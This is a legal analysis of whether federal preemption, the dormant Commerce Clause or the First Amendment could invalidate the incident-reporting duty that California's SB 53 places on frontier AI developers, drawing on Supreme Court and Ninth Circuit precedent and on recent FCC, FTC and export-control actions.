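No court has ruled on whether federal law preempts SB 53's incident reporting duty. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes four ways the question could reach a court. A large frontier developer could sue the state attorney general in advance, or raise preemption as a defense if the attorney general sought a penalty. The Justice Department could sue California, and so could another state if it showed that the duty injured it or its citizens. Ropes & Gray adds that a company suing in advance must face a credible threat of enforcement. Smaller frontier developers would find that hard to show, because SB 53's civil penalties don't apply to them.

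Federal law can displace even a modest state reporting duty, such as a short confidential report ordinarily due within 15 days. The Supreme Court has struck down state reporting requirements for oil tankers, insurance companies and health plans. In each case a federal statute or an agreement with a foreign government displaced the state rule, so a judge should begin by asking whether any such statute or agreement exists for AI.

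### Is there a federal law to preempt with?

Ropes & Gray explains that the December 2025 order can't preempt state law by itself because it is neither a statute nor a regulation authorized by Congress.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Three men who weren't authorized to work in the United States had used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms, and Kansas convicted them of identity theft. Federal law also punishes people who use false documents to get work, and federal officials decide whom to prosecute under it. The men argued that state prosecutions interfered with those federal choices. The Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers, and that state and federal law often overlap without conflicting.

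The administration's wish for "minimally burdensome" AI regulation is a preference in this sense. Federal lawyers could correctly answer that President Trump also directed agencies that hold powers from Congress, but what those agencies can do depends on what Congress allowed. The order also weakens the government's case, because in the Federal Register text Trump told officials to act against state laws "until such a national standard exists", which concedes that it doesn't exist yet. Ropes & Gray thinks courts may even question the federal government's standing to sue (its right to bring the case at all) for that reason.

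The closest federal statute is CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Its implementing rule isn't in force, and Congress didn't include a clause displacing state reporting rules. Federal securities law also requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about a material cyber incident, usually within four business days of deciding it is material. Neither law forbids a developer from telling California about an incident.

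There is no general federal law on AI incidents for SB 53 to conflict with. A challenger would need to find a narrower federal law that conflicts with a particular report, or argue that federal laws on other subjects imply preemption.

### Can a developer obey both laws?

A company can almost always comply with both state and federal reporting requirements, and companies routinely file overlapping incident reports. For example, California requires hospitals to report breaches of patients' medical information to the state within 15 business days, while the federal health privacy rule allows up to 60 days. A hospital can comply with both by reporting to the state first and the federal government later.

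A developer could have difficulty reporting an incident if federal law made some of the report's contents secret. Private companies' information usually isn't classified, since the ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design from the moment it exists, even if a private person came up with it. If a model gave a user working details of a nuclear weapon, and the user caused a catastrophe, the developer couldn't put those details in a report to Cal OES.

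But SB 53 requires only a short and plain statement of what happened. A developer could write that its model had given expert-level help with a nuclear weapon without including the help itself. If even that sentence revealed a secret protected by federal law, a judge could excuse that report and leave the reporting duty in place for every other incident. SB 53 itself provides for this result, because it stops applying only "to the extent" that federal law preempts it.

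A valid federal order forbidding a company to discuss an incident would have the same limited effect. The judge would have to check that a statute allowed the agency to impose such secrecy, since a request from the White House would not be enough. A particular developer in this unusual position would therefore have a good defense, but the conflict would be a very poor reason to strike down the reporting duty itself.

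### Does the report obstruct a federal purpose?

A state law can also be preempted because it obstructs what Congress was trying to do, even if companies can obey both state and federal law. The Justice Department would probably favor this argument most, since it does not require a direct contradiction between the two.

The department could argue that the federal government deliberately chose voluntary cooperation. It could add that developers speak frankly to federal technical agencies because those agencies don't punish them, and that a state penalty of up to $1 million would lead developers to involve lawyers in those conversations. The department would compare this to the airbag case of 2000, in which federal regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice.

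The comparison fails because the regulators in that case had adopted a formal safety standard under a statute, and nobody has adopted one for AI incidents. A judge would have to infer Congress's purpose from its silence, and the Supreme Court's justices have become wary of such inferences. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that generally supports uniform federal AI policy, quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's warning in a 2019 uranium mining case that a preemptive purpose must be "sought in the text and structure of the statute at issue."

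The report also seems unlikely to obstruct federal work. It comes after the incident, doesn't tell the developer how to build or release a model, and leaves the developer free to talk to federal agencies. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, refused to block a state law that required employers to warn workers about upcoming federal immigration inspections. That law came much closer to interfering with federal work than a confidential report to a disaster agency does.

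#### What the equivalence clause adds

The equivalence clause helps California because it shows the Legislature meant state reporting to fit with federal reporting rules. If Cal OES designated a federal standard, a company that still chose to file twice would have trouble blaming California for the duplication.

That defense is weaker today than it sounds. Cal OES has not designated any federal standard and doesn't have to, so the clause currently relieves no one of state reporting duties. A judge would look at how the law works in practice and might give little weight to a power the agency had never used. If a federal standard existed and Cal OES refused without good reason to designate it, a challenger could use the clause against the state. The state already has a good answer to the claim of conflict, however, because there is no federal reporting standard for its rule to obstruct.

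The clause also creates a small preemption problem. Once a developer elects a federal standard, California can punish it for failing to report to a federal agency. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws used state law to sue a consultant who had allegedly lied to the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim because the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is federal in character and the FDA could punish fraud itself. A developer accused of hiding an incident from a federal agency could make a similar argument.

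California could answer that the developer volunteered for the arrangement and that, unlike the FDA, an agency that only publishes voluntary guidance has no enforcement system for a state to disturb. That answer is fairly convincing for guidance, but less so for a binding federal rule with its own penalties. The developer's argument wouldn't affect the ordinary state report, which goes to California and concerns only California's rule. The part of SB 53 that accommodates federal law may therefore be slightly easier to challenge than the duty it replaces.

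### Has federal law taken over the whole field?

*United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about oil tankers, is a natural starting point for challengers who rely on field preemption. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Washington State adopted safety rules for tankers. One of them required ships using its waters to report certain accidents to the state, including accidents that happened elsewhere. The Supreme Court struck down this rule, along with rules on crew training, navigation and the crew's knowledge of English. Despite Washington's interest in having the information, the Court concluded that Congress intended the Coast Guard's regulations to be the only source of a ship's duty to report such accidents.

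The decision is unfavorable for California because it concerned reports to a state agency about dangerous accidents, from companies that operate worldwide. It also shows that a state can lose even if its reporting form is short.

But the Coast Guard already had detailed rules on reporting accidents, and Congress had regulated shipping since the 1790s. The justices relied on that long federal history when they declined to presume that state law should survive. Frontier AI has no comparable federal statute, regulator or reporting rule. A judge can't sensibly conclude that federal regulation leaves no room for the states in a field the federal government has hardly begun to regulate.

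The federal interest might be dominant enough to displace state law even without detailed federal regulation. Nuclear safety is the obvious comparison, since SB 53 is also concerned with mass deaths and the federal government has long controlled the safety of nuclear plants. But that control rests on the Atomic Energy Act, and states still decide for economic reasons whether to allow new plants. A field preemption claim against SB 53 should fail today. *Locke* would become much more important if Congress created a detailed federal reporting system, because a court might then displace California's rule without an express preemption clause.

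### Do national security and foreign affairs change the answer?

The most serious preemption argument available without a new statute rests on national security. A stolen frontier model could end up with a hostile government, and a report explaining how it was stolen might help the next thief. Federal lawyers could argue that such incidents are solely a federal matter, and that every additional state office holding reports gives spies another target. SB 53 doesn't let developers redact their incident reports to reduce that risk.

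The argument for preemption also has support in a Supreme Court case about a California disclosure law. In 1999 the state required insurance companies doing business there to tell its insurance commissioner about policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families recover unpaid claims. President Bill Clinton's administration preferred a voluntary system and had negotiated agreements with Germany, Austria and France to support it. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down the California law by five votes to four, even though none of the agreements expressly displaced state law. The majority thought compulsory disclosure undermined the president's diplomacy, which relied on voluntary cooperation.

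The dispute over AI incident reporting looks similar to *Garamendi*, with AI developers in place of insurers. The administration again wants voluntary cooperation with an industry, while California demands disclosure. But Clinton had made formal agreements with other countries to settle a dispute over past wrongs, and no such agreement appears to govern AI incidents. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override state criminal procedure, even though President George W. Bush issued it to carry out an international court's judgment. The Court treated cases like *Garamendi* as a narrow group about settling claims with foreign countries.

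The Ninth Circuit has gone further than the Supreme Court in protecting foreign affairs from state interference. In 2012 it struck down a California law that helped victims of the Armenian genocide sue insurers, without finding a conflict with a specific federal policy. The court asked whether the state's real purpose lay outside its traditional responsibilities and intruded on foreign affairs. SB 53 passes that test easily, because it doesn't single out or judge a foreign country, and preparing for disasters is a traditional job of state government. An incident may involve foreign spies, but so may a break-in at a power plant, and states still require people to report many kinds of danger.

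SB 53 also exempts the reports from the state's public records law and requires Cal OES to strongly consider national security before passing one on. These safeguards would be harder to defend if hackers broke into the state's files. Even then, a judge would need a federal law to enforce, not just a reasonable fear of leaks, to block the reporting requirement.

#### Federal control over releases since June 2026

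The federal government has a better preemption argument now than when Trump signed the December 2025 order, because it has started to influence when the strongest models are released. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. In October the legal publication Lawfare called the emerging arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

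The voluntary framework created in June adds little to a preemption claim. Under *Kansas v. Garcia*, voluntary cooperation doesn't displace state law because it isn't itself law. The party claiming preemption also has to prove it, which would be difficult while the government keeps the framework's terms secret.

Export controls are different because they are binding and come from a 2018 statute that gives the president wide discretion. The government would rely on *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had given the president flexible powers over sanctions on Burma, and the state's separate penalties reduced his bargaining power.

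A report to Cal OES doesn't reduce the president's control over exports in that way. It can't delay a release or bring back a model that the Commerce Department has ordered withdrawn. The 2018 statute has an express preemption clause, but it concerns foreign boycotts. If California gave itself the power to order emergency shutdowns, as the Governor's office proposed in November, it might shut down a model that federal officials wanted to keep running. The Justice Department would then have a much stronger case. Federal control over releases shows a growing federal interest, but it doesn't yet conflict with incident reporting alone.

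### Could the Federal Communications Commission preempt the duty?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcast and other communications services. The December 2025 order directs the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, to open a proceeding on creating a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models", which would override conflicting state laws. Of the order's instructions, this one is the closest to SB 53's subject.

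The FCC had already taken an interest in state AI laws. On September 30, 2025, it opened an inquiry into state and local obstacles to building wired networks. In a single sentence of the notice, it asked whether laws that "govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting telecommunications service, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. In a separate proposal on wireless networks, the agency asked the public to "provide legal theories" on how it could preempt state AI laws, which suggests that its authority to do so is unclear.

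#### The case for FCC authority

Section 253 of the Communications Act bars state requirements that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service, or have that effect, and requires the FCC to preempt them. Communications companies increasingly rely on AI, and industry groups told the FCC that these companies use it to detect fraud, route calls, manage networks and serve customers. A badly written state AI law might stop a phone company from using a tool it needs to run its network, and the FCC could then have a reasonable claim to intervene.

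A bipartisan group of attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, opposed the idea in December 2025. In Arizona et al.'s *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), they argued that AI is generally an "information service", a legal category for services that generate, store or process information. The FCC can't regulate these services the way it regulates telephone companies. The attorneys general also argued that section 253 requires an actual or effective prohibition, and that the FCC hadn't defined AI or identified a state law that prohibited anyone's service. As an example of overreach, they suggested that the FCC's theory could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of citations invented by AI.

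The California Attorney General's office called the FCC's inquiry "a dangerous overreach" in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Nineteen states repeated their opposition a month later in the wireless proceeding (California et al., *Reply Comments of the States*, 2026).

The states' argument is even stronger for incident reporting than for AI laws in general. Training a frontier model isn't providing telephone service, and telling Cal OES about a catastrophe doesn't prevent anyone from providing it. Section 253 also preserves competitively neutral state requirements needed to "protect the public safety and welfare". The attorneys general thought this exception too narrow to protect every legitimate AI law, but a duty to report deaths and catastrophes fits it rather well.

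#### *Mozilla* and *ACA Connects*

Two decisions on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, show why the FCC can't solve the problem by announcing a national policy.

In 2018 the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, reclassified broadband as an information service, and barred states from adopting net neutrality rules of their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the repeal but threw out the ban on state rules, because the FCC had given up the authority it needed for the ban when it reclassified broadband. The attorneys general quoted the court's conclusion that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law."

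Industry groups tried to block California's net neutrality law by arguing that it conflicted with the federal policy of light regulation. They lost in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), where the Ninth Circuit held that a federal agency's decision not to regulate can displace state law only if the agency had the power to regulate. That reasoning rebuts much of the federal case against SB 53, because an agency with no authority over frontier developers can't displace California's law by preferring light regulation.

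The FCC could distinguish both cases by pointing to section 253, which gives it express power to preempt some state laws. But that power covers barriers to telecommunications service, so it doesn't supply the authority the FCC would need here. A court might rule differently if a state AI law actually stopped phone companies from running their networks, but SB 53 doesn't do that.

#### What the agency has done since

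On December 17, 2025, Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC would open the proceeding Trump had asked for and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025). Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, said at the same hearing that without a federal framework "there is nothing for the FCC to preempt".

There is no sign that the proceeding has begun. FedScoop counted the agency's 90 days from the date of the order, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) correctly counted them from the publication of the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, which is overdue. If Commerce had published that list on December 5, 2026, Carr would have had until March 5, 2027 just to open the proceeding.

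The 2025 inquiry has since moved on to more routine matters. In June 2026 the agency proposed rules to prevent excessive delays, fees and other barriers to wired networks (FCC, 2026). *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026) mentioned AI as a reason the country needs fast networks.

The FCC is still willing to challenge California's regulations. In October, after a request from AT&T, it was considering an order to preempt the state's rules on retiring old copper telephone lines (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules*). Whatever the merits of that order, telephone lines are clearly within the FCC's jurisdiction.

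The FCC already runs an incident reporting system, which requires communications companies to report serious network outages confidentially and lets state agencies apply for access to the reports. But its authority over those companies doesn't extend to everyone who trains an AI model. If the FCC adopted a preemptive reporting standard for frontier developers without new authority from Congress, a court would very probably strike it down.

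### Does the Federal Trade Commission's theory reach incident reports?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The December 2025 order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when this prohibition preempts state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". The FTC missed the March deadline. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Comments closed on July 31. The statement was apparently still a proposal on November 29, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's federal attempts to override state AI laws.

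The FTC argues that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems will try to give users accurate answers. In its view, a company that secretly trains a model to pursue an ideological goal instead may be deceiving those users. If a state law required a company to do this, the company would have to violate section 5 to obey the state. The FTC (2026) therefore described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

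That conclusion is reasonable if a state law requires deception, but finding such a law is harder. The FTC's main example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed and replaced, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out. The FTC also objected to the replacement because it might make AI companies liable for their customers' discrimination.

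In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might argue more broadly that a state law obstructs section 5 by making undisclosed distortion more likely, even if the law doesn't require it. A company afraid of state liability could quietly adjust its model's answers and find the changes hard to explain to users.

ICLE found both versions unconvincing. It knew of no state AI law that made complying with section 5 impossible, and noted that state consumer protection laws have long operated alongside the FTC Act. The FTC relied on a 1988 decision about natural gas, which federal law regulates comprehensively, whereas section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct. ICLE's criticism carries extra weight because ICLE agrees with the administration that a patchwork of state AI rules is harmful.

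The statement's legal form is another weakness. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that the FTC can't preempt state law through a policy statement. A final statement would tell companies how the commission reads section 5, but it wouldn't create a binding rule. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The FDA had declared in the introduction to a regulation that federal law preempted certain lawsuits over drug warnings. The Court gave that declaration no deference and allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

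Whether SB 53's reporting duty survives doesn't depend on any of this, because an incident report doesn't alter a model's output and goes to a government agency instead of a consumer. Arnold & Porter writes that state transparency laws can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users, and a confidential report to Cal OES is an even easier case.

The argument for applying the theory to SB 53's reporting duty is too remote to take seriously. The FTC would have to argue, roughly, that a developer might make its model refuse more chemistry questions to avoid an incident it would have to report, and then fail to tell users. But the reporting rule doesn't require any refusals, a developer that added them could disclose them, and most users don't expect help with chemical weapons.

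Section 5 of the FTC Act is more likely to support incident reporting than to displace it. If a developer publicly promised to report serious incidents and then hid one, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. EPIC argues more broadly that companies are more likely to deceive consumers by ignoring state AI laws than by obeying them.

### Why equivalence would not survive an express ban

California's good position depends on Congress having legislated so little. The equivalence clause can help show that state and federal rules work together, but it can't override a federal statute that forbids the state rule.

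Vermont required health insurers and other payers to send the state data on medical claims, which it used to study costs and quality. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court held that Vermont couldn't apply this rule to an employer's self-funded plan because ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, displaces state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. The Court reasoned that reporting was a central part of ERISA's system and that different or even parallel state rules could create wasteful costs. ERISA displaced Vermont's rule even though the state wanted the data for a different purpose from the federal government's.

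If Congress barred states from requiring frontier developers to report AI incidents, California's willingness to accept a federal report instead would not exempt its law, because the ban would apply no matter how reasonable the state was being. Cal OES couldn't preserve the duty by designating the federal statute either, since a developer's duty to meet the designated standard is itself a duty under state law.

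The wording of the ban would still matter. Some federal statutes displace only state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In medical device cases, the Supreme Court has read that phrase to let states provide remedies for violating duties identical to federal ones. Under similar wording, California might still penalize a developer that elected the federal standard and failed to meet it, because the state would be enforcing the same duty. The *Buckman* problem would remain, but the equivalence clause could then preserve a small role for the state attorney general even after California's own deadlines and definitions were displaced.

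## Whether the Commerce Clause or the First Amendment bars the duty

A preemption claim needs a federal law, but two parts of the Constitution limit the states even when Congress has not acted. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long read it to stop states from obstructing that trade. The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. A large frontier developer could bring either claim against SB 53 now, and the Justice Department could support the suit. The department might also be able to bring a Commerce Clause claim in its own name, but the speech rights at stake belong to the developers.

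The First Amendment claim is much more serious than the Commerce Clause claim because the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly blocked California laws that required companies to disclose information.

### The Commerce Clause

Lawyers call this limit the "dormant" Commerce Clause because it applies where Congress hasn't legislated. A company can use it to challenge a state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses, controls conduct outside the state, or burdens interstate trade far more than it helps the state.

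A Commerce Clause challenge to SB 53 can't rely on discrimination, which is usually the best argument because courts strike down nearly every law that favors local companies over outsiders. Ropes & Gray points out that most state AI laws don't expressly favor in-state developers, and SB 53 imposes the same reporting duty wherever a company has its headquarters. If anything, the burden falls mainly on California companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in the state.

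#### Incidents outside California

The argument about conduct outside the state looks stronger at first. SB 53's reporting duty applies to the developer wherever the incident happens. If a San Francisco company lost control of a model and a patient in a German hospital died as a result, the company would have to report it to Cal OES. The act's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California.

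*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes this argument very hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows confined in very small pens. The state imports almost all of its pork, so the ban mostly affected farms elsewhere. The producers argued that the Constitution forbids nearly any state law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule, although they disagreed about other parts of the case.

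A duty to report incidents interferes with out-of-state business much less than the pork ban did. Farmers had to change how they housed their animals to keep selling in California. A developer can keep training and running its models in Texas as before, and only has to send California a short account if something goes badly wrong.

Ropes & Gray suggests that states could defend some AI laws by arguing that a company can adjust what it offers in one state. California has little need for that argument in defending incident reporting, because the duty doesn't require a company to offer a different version of a model anywhere. The argument also doesn't fit, because the duty applies regardless of which version Californians use.

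*Ross* left open challenges to laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning to strike down the part of a California law that made residents pay artists a royalty when they resold art in other states. California would likewise struggle to justify demanding a report from a company that trained a frontier model in Texas, used it only there and never dealt with Californians. A court could avoid the problem by presuming, as California courts usually do, that the Legislature didn't mean to regulate conduct elsewhere. But only a company like that would escape the duty, and the leading American developers all have customers in California.

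#### Burdens and benefits

Under the remaining Commerce Clause test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats local and outside businesses alike survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would name Arizona as their origin. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, which already had a packing plant nearby in California and would have had to build another for about $200,000.

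The justices in *Ross* disagreed about the *Pike* test. Three thought judges had no sensible way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, but a majority kept the test. Five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, even though the producers lost. *Pike* claims are therefore hard to win, but they can succeed, and a state AI law that is expensive enough could be vulnerable to one.

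Incident reporting is a small burden, since the state form has four items and a developer may never have to fill it in. California benefits from a warning about a model that its residents may be using, even if the first deaths were in Germany.

The more plausible burden comes from having several state rules at once. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that required trucks to have curved mudguards, because Arkansas required straight ones. A truck crossing both states would have had to stop and change its mudguards. But a developer that faces a 15-day deadline in California and 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours. Every state also has its own data breach notification law. The deadlines vary, and national companies have complied with them for years.

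The argument would be stronger if dozens of states adopted reporting rules with different definitions of an incident, because a judge might then question whether each additional report added anything useful. With three fairly similar laws, that concern is remote.

The business groups that sued over California's climate disclosure laws in 2024 included a Commerce Clause claim, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The district judge dismissed that claim in early 2025, and the appeal centered on free speech instead. xAI also made a Commerce Clause claim against Colorado's AI law, Jenner & Block notes, but that case ended without a ruling on it.

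### How strictly courts review compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak. In 1943 the Supreme Court relied on it to stop public schools from making children salute the flag. Requiring a company to state a fact about its business is a much smaller intrusion, and governments routinely do it through food labels, tax returns and workplace injury logs. Courts therefore apply stricter or looser tests depending on what the speaker must say and in what setting.

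*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) sets the most lenient test. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure. A state can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. Ohio's purpose was to prevent deception, but the Ninth Circuit has accepted others, such as public health.

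Other rules about commercial speech (roughly, speech connected to a sale or other business transaction) have to pass intermediate scrutiny. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going much further than necessary.

Strict scrutiny usually applies when a state compels other kinds of speech because of their content. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and that no less intrusive measure would serve it. Few laws survive this test, so a challenger's main aim is to persuade the judge to apply it.

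### Two reporting duties the Ninth Circuit blocked

Both of the Ninth Circuit's most worrying precedents for SB 53 date from 2024, and both concerned reports to the California attorney general.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's social media company challenged California's AB 587. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about posts in those categories. The attorney general would then publish the reports. The district judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on contentious political subjects and had little to do with selling anything. California later agreed not to enforce these reporting requirements.

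In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade group for internet companies challenged a rule in a children's online safety law that required businesses to write an assessment before offering a service children were likely to use. The assessment had to cover risks such as children seeing harmful content, and the business had to plan how to reduce those risks. The attorney general could demand a copy but had to keep it confidential, and the assessments were exempt from public records requests. The Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny and found the rule probably unconstitutional.

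Under *NetChoice*, California cannot rely on the simplest defense of incident reporting, that only the government will read the reports. The state made that argument about the children's assessments, and the court answered that the First Amendment can apply even when the government is the only reader.

But the court objected mainly to the subject of the assessments, because the state was making companies decide which content might harm children and then restrict it. The court compared this to recruiting companies as censors. It suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. It also contrasted the assessments with a state rule that only required companies to count and disclose the privacy requests they received. A duty to report incidents is closer to that rule than to the assessments.

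A third ruling extends the same line of cases to a law that wasn't about disclosure. California had protected employees who refused to attend meetings about their employer's political or religious opinions. In October 2026, Judge Richard Tallman (2026) applied strict scrutiny to that law in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* because it depended on the topic of the speech and on whose opinion it expressed. A developer could similarly describe SB 53 as a law that compels one kind of company to speak on one topic. However, that description would fit almost any reporting law, and an account of how a model injured somebody is very different from an employer's views on religion.

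### The climate disclosure ruling

The most useful precedent for California is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two 2023 climate laws that a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided on November 9, 2026. Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, wrote one of those laws, SB 253. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

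SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from suppliers, customers and others it doesn't control. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on how climate change threatens their finances.

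The Ninth Circuit let California enforce the Scope 1 and 2 reporting rules. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated the required figures as commercial speech because they are factual, concern a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions". It found that the rules probably pass intermediate scrutiny, and stressed that no company had to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy. It didn't decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied.

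The court held that Scope 3 emissions, which come from other businesses, were too loosely connected to a company's own operations and transactions for reporting them to be commercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the Scope 3 rule probably fails. SB 261 failed because the court saw the disclosures it required as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject. As Morrison Foerster explains, companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should influence their strategy.

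An incident report is much closer to Scope 1 reporting than to SB 261, because it describes a past event involving the company's own model. But the ruling also shows how much depends on evidence. The court credited studies in which companies cut emissions by roughly 7% to 8% when they had to report Scope 1 and 2 figures. It rejected another of California's justifications, preventing misleading environmental claims, because the state hadn't shown that such claims were common. If a developer challenged SB 53, California would need to show what incident reports allow it to do.

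The decision concerns only preliminary injunctions, so both sides can still bring new evidence. According to WilmerHale, a petition for the full court to rehear the case was due around November 23, and Supreme Court review is possible. The district judge must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stay in effect without the Scope 3 rule. SB 53 has a clause meant to keep the rest of the law in effect if a court strikes down part of it.

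### *xAI v. Bonta*

The next important ruling will probably come in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's explainer *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

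*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the company's three constitutional claims. The company argues that California is compelling it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok, and that strict scrutiny applies. It also argues that the law is too vague to follow, and that revealing trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of its property. It says even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

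On March 4, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. On the early record, he considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. He later paused the case while xAI appealed.

California defends AB 2013 as a source of facts that help people choose between products. Its attorney general called this "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Popular AI reports that the state also argues that a general description is enough to comply, and that xAI has yet to name a specific secret the law would force it to reveal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, supports California and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that laws that add accurate information about commercial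 products should face a relaxed standard of review.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, but her question doesn't show how she will vote. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and there has been no sign of one since. AB 2013 remains in force.

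Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a ruling for xAI might invalidate existing AI transparency laws and prevent new ones. The effect on incident reporting would depend on the Ninth Circuit's reasons. If the court held that forcing a company to publish facts about its training data exposes trade secrets to competitors, SB 53's confidential reports would be largely unaffected. If it held that facts about how an AI company operates aren't commercial speech unless they appear in an advertisement or a sale, a challenge to SB 53 would become much easier.

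A ruling for California on AB 2013 would be of limited help in defending the incident reporting duty. The state defends AB 2013's summaries on the ground that they inform the public, but incident reports don't inform the public.

### Where incident reports fit

| California law | What a company must disclose | Who receives it | Ninth Circuit's view so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 587 | How it defines and handles categories such as hate speech | The attorney general, then the public | Probably unconstitutional |
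| Children's online safety law | Risks to children, including from harmful content | The attorney general, confidentially | Probably unconstitutional |
| SB 253, Scope 1 and 2 | Emissions from its own operations and purchased energy | The public | Probably constitutional |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions from suppliers, customers and others | The public | Probably unconstitutional |
| SB 261 | How climate change threatens its finances | The public | Probably unconstitutional |
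| AB 2013 | A summary of its training data | The public | Undecided |
| SB 53's incident reporting duty | What happened and why it qualifies | Cal OES, confidentially | No case |

The content of a required disclosure mattered more in these cases than its audience. The Ninth Circuit accepted public reports of facts about a company's own operations and rejected confidential reports that called for opinions about harmful content. On that pattern, SB 53's incident report requirement has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. A developer has to explain what happened and why it qualifies as an incident, but it doesn't have to apologize, agree that frontier AI is dangerous or support regulation.

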